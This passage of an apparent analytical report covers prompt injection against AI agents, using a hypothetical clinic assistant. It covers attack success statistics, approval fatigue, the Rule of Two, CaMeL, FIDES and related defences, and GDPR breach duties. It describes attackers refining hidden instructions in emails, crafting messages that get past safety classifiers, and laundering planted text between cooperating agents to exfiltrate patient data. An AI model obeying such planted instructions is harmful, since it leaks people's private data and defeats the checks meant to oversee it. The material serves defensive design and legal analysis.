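An average can also hide large differences between targets. If one clinic in a hundred has an assistant that always follows a certain message, and the other 99 assistants never do, the average success rate is 1%. The formula predicts that sending the message to every clinic a hundred times would compromise about 63 of them, but it would compromise only one. That clinic would have no protection against the message, and couldn't learn this from the published average.

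Attackers can raise their chance of success by learning from failed attempts, as Radware did when it kept revising its ShadowLeak email. Suppose each of an attacker's first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and each of the next 50 has a 5% chance because the attacker learned from the early failures. The chance of at least one success is then about 95%, compared with 63% for an attacker who learned nothing.

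An attacker can do this learning on their own account, where the clinic can't see it, and send the clinic only the finished message. The same message may also work on many other users of the same product. Anthropic warns that one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every agent that summarises it. The number of attempts a clinic receives is therefore a poor guide to the risk it faces.

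### Human approval

When a person must confirm an action, an attacker has to trick that person as well as the model. Confirmation can work well for a rare and important action that the person understands. For example, almost any receptionist would refuse to let an assistant send forty patient records to an unfamiliar address.

Most requests are much less striking. Suppose the assistant asks for approval a hundred times each working day and one request in ten thousand is hostile. The receptionist would see a hostile request about every five months, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Reading each request carefully for half a minute would take 50 minutes a day, a large part of the time the assistant was meant to save, so anyone in that position would start to skim.

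This is approval fatigue, and making fewer requests helps. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong, is harder to reduce. It can affect a well-rested person on the first request of the day. Better models may make it worse, because people who almost never see the assistant make a mistake have good reason to trust it and little practice in spotting its mistakes.

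How well a person can judge an action also depends on what the approval screen shows. If the model describes its own action, an attacker steering the model may be able to influence the description. Ordinary software should therefore build the screen from the actual tool call and show the full address and the attached files. Even then, the receptionist may not know whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a patient's new specialist.

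The AEPD warns against shifting all responsibility to the supervisor. A clinic could do this by giving the receptionist a hundred requests a day and treating each approval as proof that somebody had checked. After a breach, the record would include the receptionist's approval to send the data, but no sign that the clinic had made careful checking impossible.

The AEPD suggests ways to make human supervision effective. These include requiring it for tools that could have a greater impact, making an agent's actions reversible and giving supervisors a way to escalate doubtful cases. Another is the "four eyes" principle, under which a second person has to agree. At the clinic, appointment reminders could go out without approval, while a message with test results to a new address might need approval from two people. The clinic could also hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so that staff could cancel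 a mistake.

The clinic could also measure how well approval works. Many organisations send staff harmless imitation phishing emails and count how many people click. The clinic could similarly insert an occasional fake bad request and record whether the receptionist rejects it. If staff approved half of these requests, that would suggest approval stops about half of such attacks, and the clinic would have a reason to change the process before blaming anyone.

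In Claude Code's default setting, a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls does some of the checking that would otherwise fall to the user. Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier as it would a person. But an attacker can study the classifier and find a message that gets past it every time, whereas two people may react differently to the same request.

### The cost to attackers

AI companies accept that these defences are imperfect. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The companies argue that the defences are still worth having because attacks that succeed less often are more expensive and less attractive.

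Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life. The test attacker can practise on the scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up the agent, and each further attempt increases the chance that someone will notice. Some tests also leave out safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. With safeguards switched on, the success rate against Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

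This argument is fairly strong for mass attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, roughly one attack in 170 worked on Fable 5, but fewer than one in 1,000 worked on Fable 5.1. A criminal who sends the same message to everybody would need about six times as many targets to get the same number of successes. A provider that scans tool results for many customers may also spot a repeated message and could then block it for all of them.

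Detection helps less when an attack targets one organisation. If the assistant ignores a planted instruction and writes a normal summary, the user won't know about the attempt. The failed attempt serves as a warning only if a filter flags it and someone checks the record.

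## What can the design of the system guarantee?

Some defences are designed on the assumption that the model will eventually follow a planted instruction. They use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, so the protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content that strangers control and can communicate externally. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison named this combination and advised users to avoid it.

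The advice was mainly for people who connect tools themselves. When researchers find the combination in one company's product, the company can usually block the route by which data leaves. No company can do this for a user who adds one supplier's mail tool to another's web tool. A single tool can also provide the whole combination, as GitHub's MCP server did by letting an agent read public reports that anyone could file, open private code and publish changes.

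Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) builds on the trifecta. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. Here, a session means work that starts with an empty context, not a login session.

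The main difference is in the third condition. Willison's covers only ways to send data out, because he was concerned with theft. Meta's also covers changes such as deleting a file or making a payment. Suppose the clinic's assistant could read all mail and delete old letters but couldn't send anything. It would avoid the trifecta, and an attacker couldn't obtain the letters, but a planted instruction could still make it erase the archive. Under Meta's rule, the assistant would need supervision.

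Meta's rule still permits some harmful setups. A clinic's assistant with no access to patient records could read mail from strangers and change appointments on its own. An instruction planted in a message might then make it cancel a whole day's bookings. The rule would prevent this only if the clinic counted the appointment book as a sensitive system.

Meta also allows an agent to switch between pairs during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before opening internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because any planted text from the web is still in the context. Long-term memory creates a similar problem, because a poisoned note can bring a stranger's text into a new session that appears to contain only trusted input.

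### The AEPD's three permitted pairs

The AEPD traces the rule to a 2021 principle for browser security. Its version for agents is strict about automatic actions, which include changing the agent's own memory and copying sensitive information to another store inside the organisation. This version permits three pairs, each with a condition.

| Permitted pair | The AEPD's condition | What the clinic's assistant could do |
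|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive data | No automatic action with effects inside or outside the organisation, unless a person supervises it | Read all mail, search the archive and show a receptionist a summary or draft |
| Sensitive data and automatic action | Guarantees that the information is intact and secure | Send appointment reminders based on entries made by staff |
| Untrusted input and automatic action | No access to sensitive information or personal data | Answer questions about opening hours without access to the archive |

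The clinic would have to be careful with the second pair. The archive belongs to the clinic, but patients and other outsiders wrote many of its letters, so an assistant that sends mail automatically shouldn't read those letters.

The clinic cannot apply the third pair literally, because a patient's email is itself personal data and often concerns their health. Under a practical reading, the assistant would see only the message it is answering and start with an empty context for the next patient.

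The AEPD describes the rule as a mandatory minimum focused on cybersecurity. Following it doesn't ensure that the clinic complies with data protection law. For example, the reminder service in the table could follow the rule and still send a woman's appointment details to an address she no longer uses. The clinic must also limit the data the agent uses and make sure that information affecting a decision about someone is complete, up to date and free of bias. Further limits apply to automated actions that involve children or special categories of data, such as health data.

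### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe six design patterns for agents with narrower tasks.

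| Pattern | How it works | What planted text may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a message the agent sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
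| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify the information that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which can call tools and models without tools | Falsify information that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

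Rahman and Kim's split between planning and reading resembles the dual LLM pattern.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. This seems right for someone who asks an assistant to tell colleagues about a holiday. But most of the clinic's work begins with a patient's email. Even a fixed plan gives only partial protection when the task is to answer a message, because text planted in the message can influence what information goes into the reply.

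In one of the paper's ten case studies, which is closer to the clinic's needs, a chatbot collects a patient's symptoms and passes them to a doctor. In the strictest version, the model must record the symptoms in a form with no free-text fields, which leaves no room for planted instructions.

The clinic could treat appointment requests the same way. A model without tools would read each email and return one of three values, "cancel", "move" or "new", with a date. Ordinary software would then apply the request only to the sender's own appointments. A planted instruction could make the model choose the wrong value or date for that patient, but it couldn't give access to the archive or affect anyone else.

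The form would also discard anything that didn't fit. If a patient asked to move an appointment and mentioned chest pain, the software would move the appointment and nobody would read about the pain. The form therefore needs a fourth value that sends the email to a receptionist, and the clinic would have to test how reliably the model uses it.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code patterns and tracks where data comes from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a receptionist asks a clinic's AI assistant to send Mrs Novak's latest blood results to the specialist named in her referral letter.

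1. A model called the planner sees the receptionist's request and descriptions of the tools, but no letters. It writes a short program to find the referral letter, extract the specialist's address, fetch the results and send them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It finds the letter and stores it without showing it to the planner.
3. The interpreter gives the letter to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for an email address.
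4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record its source and who may read it. The blood results have their own tags.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the action against a policy. The clinic's policy might allow blood results to go only to the patient or to a doctor in the clinic's directory.

If the letter contains a planted instruction to search other patients' records, no search takes place, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't call tools.

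But the planted text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would then try to send Mrs Novak's results there. The separation between the models wouldn't prevent this, but the policy would block it because the address isn't in the directory. Source tags also help against agent data injection, since software rather than a model records which field a value came from.

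The same policy would stop a harmless request if Mrs Novak's specialist had just opened a practice and wasn't yet in the directory. Someone would then have to approve the message or add the specialist to the directory.

CaMeL also has to plan before it reads the letter. If the letter named two specialists, an ordinary agent could stop and ask which one the receptionist meant. CaMeL could do so only if the planner had included that case in its program.

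In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of early commitment caused most of the failures on ordinary tasks. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. At the clinic, this could mean sending last year's blood results. Developers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner couldn't look at an example while it worked.

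They tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using teams of agents and five language models. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The agents had no security policies switched on, so these figures reflect only the effect of CaMeL's structure. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policies halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

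### Instructions that pass between agents

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team with a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages, and ran CaMeL in all three. The database contained planted text. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details.

The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. The coordinator then included the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction, including the planted text, as its user's words and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

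Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner has no access to the data. They tested it with 949 attacks on each of the five models, using a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Compared with CaMeL in each agent, multi-CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed in the maintenance test by another 3.2 percentage points.

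Most of the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test can't show how much the design would help a current model against harder attacks. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee is also limited to teams in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. It wouldn't apply if the clinic's assistant negotiated directly with an insurer's agent.

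### Trust and secrecy labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), attaches two labels to data. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label, so text that draws on both trusted and untrusted sources is untrusted.

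For secrecy, the software takes the readers that both sources have in common. Suppose the patient, her doctor and a specialist may read a test result, while the doctor, the specialist and an insurer may read a letter. The permitted readers of a summary based on both are:

{patient, doctor, specialist} ∩ {doctor, specialist, insurer} = {doctor, specialist}

The agent's context has labels too. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planner only a name for it, so the context stays trusted. The planner can pass the stored text to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it.

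The planner in FIDES works step by step, whereas CaMeL requires a complete program at the start. The FIDES planner can open the stored text if necessary, but this makes the context untrusted, and the software then blocks consequential actions. A separate policy can allow the agent to send data if every recipient is a permitted reader.

FIDES can also let the planner see a restricted answer from the quarantined model, such as a yes or no on whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker who controlled that answer could choose which one the planner saw but couldn't add a new instruction. The clinic would still have to decide whether it could accept either outcome.

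Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. The last row shows how many tasks required the agent to choose its steps after reading the data.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent without policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
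| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks with steps that depend on the data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

After reviewing the results by hand, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the simple agent without checks and none on any agent with checks. FIDES without checks allowed 21, because the planner could open the planted text and continue working.

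The banking score is low partly because many of those tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES is designed to refuse when the file is untrusted. Answering patients' mail would often raise the same problem, so the clinic probably wouldn't match the office score.

Other tasks failed because GPT-4o had trouble working with stored text it couldn't see. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Better models can therefore recover some of the lost usefulness, but they can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

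### Successors in 2026

Comparing FIDES with an undefended agent may exaggerate the drawbacks of FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that many real agents ask a person to approve consequential actions. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor can read without approval but needs it for other tool calls. A design that can establish that an action is permitted doesn't need to ask for approval, so part of its benefit is fewer interruptions.

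Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can look for steps that comply. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no human approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

When the designs could ask people for approval, their completion rates were closer. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. These counts assume that people approve every harmless action and stop every attack, which an overworked person wouldn't always do.

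In a browser test with 84 cases for each model, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to base a decision on a stranger's text.

Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a piece of text, which the agent then trusts. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduces fatigue but makes each approval more important. If a receptionist vouched for an email in which an attacker had hidden a passage, the agent would trust the attacker's words as much as the receptionist's. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a safer approval screen to future work.

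**Checking a plan before it runs.** Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds this step to CaMeL. Suppose the clinic requires approval before test results leave the building. CaMeL would discover a missing approval only when the program tried to send the results, after it had already searched the archive and used the quarantined model. CaMeLoT first converts the program into a map of its possible states and checks a rule such as:

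AG(send_results → approved)

AG means that the rule must hold in every state on every possible path. If the rule doesn't hold, the software shows the planner a path that breaks it, and the planner can revise the program. CaMeLoT can also require something to happen eventually, for example that every urgent message reaches a doctor before the program ends. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

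**A proof can show that software enforces its rules.** LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that its interpreter prevents untrusted input from influencing protected results, except where a programmer has explicitly allowed it. The proof doesn't cover what someone might learn from whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent was about as useful as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The proof doesn't rule out such successes, because a policy can permit an action that turns out to be harmful.

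The protections in current products are often simpler and may be off by default. OpenClaw can run its tools in a separate container for each session, which limits the files and programs they can reach, but Sophos notes that users have to turn this on. A container also doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted mail tool to send an email that serves an attacker.

### What the guarantees leave out

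CaMeL and FIDES protect an agent's actions better than the accuracy of what it writes. A passage planted in a referral letter could make the quarantined model omit an allergy from its summary. The assistant would take no forbidden action, but a doctor might rely on the summary.

An agent's reply to the user can also leak data, as in EchoLeak. By default, FIDES checks tool calls but treats replies as harmless. Developers who use FIDES therefore need to check replies too, or prevent the display from loading outside content.

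**Wrong labels and policies.** The software can correctly enforce a bad rule. FIDES's test setup used an email's sender and recipients to infer who was allowed to read it, which is reasonable for office mail but might not suit a medical archive. If the clinic allowed results to go to anyone listed in a patient's record, a woman's results could go to a former husband who was still listed as her emergency contact.

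**Trusted users and tools.** These designs assume that the user's request and the tools are trustworthy, so they don't protect against a malicious add-on that the user installs. They also can't help much if a receptionist copies a stranger's text into a request, because the planner then receives it as the receptionist's own words. If a user overrides a blocked action, the guarantee no longer covers that action.

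**Indirect disclosure.** FIDES prevents the agent from copying secret data to the wrong place, but someone may still infer a secret from what the agent does. For example, if the agent books a follow-up with a cancer specialist only after a positive test, anyone who can see the booking learns the result. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking also missed some information revealed by a program's choices, and that retries could reveal more.

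Sometimes an AI assistant's next step has to depend on untrusted text. If a patient emails a clinic to ask that her records be sent to a new doctor, the clinic's assistant has to use her email to know what to do. The clinic can restrict the assistant's possible actions or ask a person to decide. If it lets the email determine the action freely, no system for tracking untrusted text can guarantee that the action is safe.

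### The cost in usefulness

Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce an agent's usefulness by up to 30% on AgentDojo. The origin-tracking design that Choi and colleagues tested reduced it even more, while AttriGuard reduced it much less but didn't stop every adaptive attack. These tests used different models and policies, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off between a stronger guarantee and a more useful agent.

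A refused task usually does much less harm than a successful attack. If the assistant couldn't handle 75 of the clinic's 300 daily messages, a receptionist could answer those by hand. But if an attacker copied patient records, the clinic couldn't undo it. For work that involves the archive, losing a quarter of the automation seems acceptable.

The same drawbacks may be too great for work with little at stake. An assistant that only gives out opening hours doesn't need CaMeL, because it has no access to anything worth stealing. The clinic could use a simple agent for those questions, a fixed form for appointment changes and a more tightly controlled agent for requests that staff make about patient records. Each agent would need its own permissions and memory, because shared memory could carry a stranger's text from the simple agent to the one that can open the archive.

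## What does data protection law require before and after an attack?

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't mention AI agents, but it applies to them because an agent is a means by which a controller handles personal data. Before an attack, the clinic needs security that fits the risk. After one, it may have to report the breach within 72 hours and tell the patients affected. The examples below assume the clinic is in Spain and a company runs the assistant for it as a processor.

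### Duties before an attack

Article 5(1)(f) requires "appropriate security" for personal data. To judge what is appropriate under Article 32, controllers and processors must consider the likelihood and severity of harm to people, the state of the art, the cost of the measures, and the nature and purposes of the processing. They must also test their measures regularly.

Testing matters more for an agent than for most software, because a supplier can replace the model without the clinic changing anything. The AEPD recommends "golden testing", in which an organisation runs a fixed set of cases through the system and compares the output with known correct results. The clinic could keep fifty old messages, plant harmless instructions in some, and run them through the assistant after every update. The AEPD also wants organisations to decide for themselves when an update goes into use.

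Article 25 requires data protection by design, so the clinic must consider patients' data when it chooses and configures the assistant. The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, or ask the organiser about that one person and see nobody else's data. Similarly, the clinic could give its assistant a tool that answers only whether Mrs Novak's results have gone to her specialist. An attacker who planted an instruction could get very little data from such a tool.

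Under Article 28, the clinic needs a contract with the company that runs the assistant. The company may use the data only on the clinic's instructions, must keep it secure and must get the clinic's permission before bringing in subcontractors. It must also help the clinic deal with breaches and provide the information the clinic needs to show that it follows the law.

The AEPD warns that contracts for online services often don't fit local law and that suppliers change them without notice. It expects controllers to check the terms when choosing a service and again while using it. If the effect on people could be serious, controllers may also need evidence beyond the paperwork, such as their own tests and a study of incidents at other organisations. A small clinic can rarely negotiate with a large AI company, so its main options are to refuse the product or connect less data to it.

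Article 35 requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures to reduce them, when processing is likely to create a high risk. The article mentions new technology as a reason to expect a high risk, and large-scale processing of health data always requires an assessment. The AEPD doesn't think using an agent automatically makes an assessment necessary. The same agent may need an assessment for one task but not for another. An organisation that already has an assessment should review it. But the AEPD expects a new round of risk management whenever an organisation adds an agent.

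A clinic almost certainly needs an impact assessment for an assistant that searches a whole archive of medical letters, unless the clinic is very small. The GDPR's preamble says that an individual doctor's patient records shouldn't count as large-scale processing. An assistant that only gives out opening hours probably doesn't need an assessment. If the assessment shows a high risk that the clinic can't reduce, even because prompt injection can't be fully prevented, Article 36 requires the clinic to consult the data protection authority before it starts using the assistant.

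### Who is responsible when an agent calls another service?

The AEPD first asks what the relationship with the other service would be if the clinic did the same job without an agent. It then checks whether the agent's software adds any processing of its own.

| What the clinic's assistant does | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| Looks up a pharmacy's opening hours without identifying anyone | No role in data protection law |
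| Has a general leaflet translated by a service that saves the receptionist's history to help with later requests | Processor |
| Sends a patient's letter to an outside language model to draft a reply | Processor |
| Sends treatment costs to the patient's insurer | Separate controller |

A service can have more than one role. If the company behind the language model also used patients' letters to train its next model, it would normally be the controller for that training. The AEPD accepts that such reuse could be lawful, but says the clinic must control it diligently.

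An agent may also create new relationships without anyone at the clinic noticing, for example by accepting a website's terms or consenting to further use of data in exchange for access. It might do this by mistake or because an attacker steered it. The AEPD says an agent shouldn't be able to give consent automatically without some kind of control.

The controller has to document where the data goes and what role each recipient has. This is difficult if the assistant can pick any service it finds, because the recipients and their roles may change from day to day. An allow-list of services therefore helps with this legal duty as well as security.

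### Private users of agents

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activity, so someone who uses an agent to sort their own mail has none of the duties described above, even though the mailbox contains data about friends and relatives. The AEPD leaves domestic use out of its guide, but notes that such use may still have legal implications.

The exemption is fairly narrow. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that it didn't cover a woman who published information about her colleagues on a public website, and in 2014 that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A self-employed person who answers clients from a private mailbox can't rely on it for that work either.

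The household exemption also covers only the user. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so the supplier of a personal agent must keep its own systems secure.

This can leave nobody with a duty to tell the people whose data is exposed in an attack. Suppose a planted email makes a personal agent send a friend's letters to a stranger. A processor has to report a breach to its controller, but here the user is exempt and has no duty to tell the friend. If the supplier counts as a controller, for instance because it uses the letters for its own purposes, it may have to report the breach itself. The friend's protection could therefore depend on how a regulator classifies the supplier. It is also unclear whether the exemption still covers a user whose hijacked agent publishes somebody's letter on the open internet, because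 the 2003 case concerned a person who had chosen to publish.

### The Bulgarian tax agency case

In July 2019, news media revealed that intruders had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that data about more than six million people had ended up on the internet. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody would misuse her data or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The agency argued that it couldn't be liable for an attack by people who didn't work for it.

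The Court of Justice of the EU ruled partly for each side in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). It held that a breach by outsiders isn't enough to prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and "in no way purports to eliminate the risks of personal data breaches". If every breach proved a violation, letting controllers show that their measures were appropriate would be pointless.

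But the controller has to show this. The court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if the people whose data leaked had to prove that the security was poor. A patient would have the same problem, since patients can't inspect the assistant's permissions or logs.

National courts must first identify the risks of a breach, including their likelihood and severity, and then assess whether the controller's security measures were appropriate to those risks. Controllers have some discretion, but a court must examine how they applied the measures and what effect the measures had in practice. An expert's report can help, but a court can't treat it as automatically decisive.

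The agency's argument about outsiders does not hold as a general rule. A controller isn't responsible for criminals' actions unless its own failure to follow the GDPR made the breach possible. Even then, it can avoid paying compensation if it proves that its failure didn't cause the harm.

*Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, adds that fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation. The national court must check that the fear is well founded.

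When the clinic's own AI agent sends the data, a further question is whether that alone proves the clinic's security was inadequate. In a January 2024 case about the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn, staff had mistakenly given one customer's purchase documents to another and got them back within about half an hour. The court held that an employee's mistake isn't enough by itself to prove inadequate security either. It would be odd to treat a mistake by the clinic's software more harshly, though neither case concerned an AI agent.

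If both the clinic and its provider are responsible for the same harm, the GDPR lets a patient claim full compensation from either one. The one that pays can then recover the other's share from it.

### Does a weakness without a cure require narrower permissions?

The clinic couldn't claim that prompt injection was unexpected. OpenAI and Britain's NCSC have both said the problem may never be completely fixed. The AEPD says that knowing about a service's past incidents is critical to assessing that service. It also tells organisations to assume that failures will happen, since failures become more likely as processing grows more complex.

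One view is that a model should have narrower permissions when a known risk can't be eliminated. Even if the clinic can't stop attackers from fooling the model, it can still limit what the model can do. The judgment supports this view by stating that controllers must take measures to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", and that the burden of proof should encourage them to do everything in their power to prevent unlawful processing.

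The opposing view is that security can be appropriate under the law even if some attacks succeed. Staff also fall for phishing emails, yet clinics aren't expected to stop using email. On this view, a clinic that bought a well-tested product, switched on its safeguards and trained its staff has done what Article 32 requires. The same judgment also supports this view, because the court said that the GDPR is meant to mitigate risks, not eliminate them.

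Suppose the same hostile email reaches two clinics. The first relies on its supplier's published figure that only 0.1% of attacks succeed, and lets its AI assistant search the whole archive and send mail without approval. It loses forty patients' test results. The second uses software that limits each task to one patient's correspondence, and loses one patient's results.

The second clinic has a reasonable defence because it can show that it foresaw the attack, chose a measure that limits the damage and tested it. The patient's loss doesn't prove that the measure was inadequate, although a court might still ask why the assistant could send results to an unknown address. The first clinic would have to explain why its assistant could search the whole archive to answer a message from one patient. The supplier's figure wouldn't help much, because it measures how often a model resists certain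 attacks, not how much data a successful attack can reach.

The first clinic could argue that tighter limits cost too much, since Article 32 mentions cost and the secure designs can make an agent refuse a substantial share of its ordinary tasks. A court might accept this argument for an assistant that sends appointment reminders. It seems much weaker for an archive of medical letters, where a leak does far more harm than a refused task.

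So the case for narrower permissions is stronger when the data is sensitive. It follows from comparing the risk with the available measures, and doesn't depend on a legal rule against imperfect software. The GDPR doesn't name any particular design, and the Rule of Two from the AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, is guidance. But a Spanish clinic that crossed what the AEPD calls a minimum threshold would have to explain that choice to the AEPD.

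Safeguards that exist mainly on paper would do little to satisfy the law. For example, if a receptionist has to approve a hundred requests a day, a court examining the practical effect could find that this approval did not protect anyone.

Even if no patient sues, regulators can impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failures under Articles 25, 28 and 32 to 35. For breaking the basic principles in Article 5, which include security, the maximum is €20 million or 4%. Fines must be proportionate, so a small clinic would normally face much less. A regulator can also order the clinic to stop using the assistant, which might harm it more than a fine.

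### A breach at the clinic, day by day

Suppose a planted email made the assistant send forty patients' test results to a stranger in November 2026.

| Date | What happens | What the GDPR requires |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 November | The assistant sends the results. Nobody notices. | The breach has occurred, but the 72 hours haven't started. |
| Monday 16 November, afternoon | The provider finds the transfer and confirms that it involved the clinic's data. | The provider must tell the clinic without undue delay. |
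| Tuesday 17 November, 10:00 | The provider tells the clinic, which disconnects the assistant. | The clinic is now aware, and the 72 hours begin. |
| Wednesday 18 November | The clinic identifies the forty patients and starts to contact them. | It must tell them without undue delay, because the risk to them is high. |
| Friday 20 November, morning | The clinic notifies the AEPD. | The 72 hours end. |
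| Tuesday 1 December | The clinic finds that the results of twelve more patients had leaked. | It must update its notice and tell those patients too. |

The 72 hours run from when the clinic becomes aware of the breach. Under the 2023 guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A controller may first investigate briefly. If a specialist's secretary had rung on Friday 13 November to ask why a referral had also gone to an unfamiliar address, the clinic would have had to look into it promptly and could not have delayed the deadline by ignoring the call.

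According to the same guidelines, a controller counts as aware once its processor has informed it. Article 33 requires the processor to do this without "undue delay" but sets no number of hours, so the clinic's contract should set a limit, such as 24 hours. Otherwise, the clinic and provider could spend days arguing about what "undue delay" means while the stranger has the results.

The notice to the AEPD must describe the breach, its likely consequences and what the clinic is doing about it. It should also give the approximate numbers of people and records affected. The clinic can send this information in stages, and should notify on time even if it hasn't finished counting. If the notice is late, the clinic must explain why. Currently, it can skip the notice only if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and it couldn't claim that if a stranger had obtained test results. It must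 keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

Article 34 has a higher threshold, requiring the clinic to tell patients directly if the breach is likely to create a high risk for them. That is the case here because the data concerns their health. Article 34 makes an exception for data that outsiders can't read, for instance because it is encrypted. The exception wouldn't apply here even if the clinic had encrypted the archive, because the assistant opened the letters and sent them in readable form.

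The message to patients has to explain clearly what happened and what they can do. The AEPD says each Spanish citizen received news of four breaches on average in 2025, so a vague letter may be easy to ignore. If the attacker might have used the assistant to write to patients, a phone call or posted letter would reassure them better than an email from the same address.

### A repaired flaw with no sign of use

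In a harder case, the provider announces on 3 December that it fixed a flaw on 15 November. Before the fix, an incoming email could have made the assistant leak data. The provider knows of no attacks that used the flaw, but neither it nor the clinic has logs from before November.

A flaw that nobody exploited isn't a personal data breach, because it didn't lead to any loss, alteration or disclosure of data, or to unauthorised access. With no sign of an attack, the clinic probably lacks the reasonable certainty that would start the 72-hour notification period. The provider may have no duty to announce the flaw either, since Article 33 requires it to report breaches. Microsoft's customers spent several months in 2025 without knowing about EchoLeak, and Article 33 alone probably didn't entitle them to a warning.

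Missing logs would weaken the clinic's defence if a patient later sued, because the clinic would have to prove that its security had been appropriate and couldn't show who had received patients' letters. The lack of logs could itself breach Article 32. But the clinic can't keep detailed logs of the assistant's work for ever, because they are another store of health data. The AEPD lists excessive retention as a threat and traceability as a safeguard. One compromise is to keep a record of each tool call and its recipient for about a year, without the full text of the letters.

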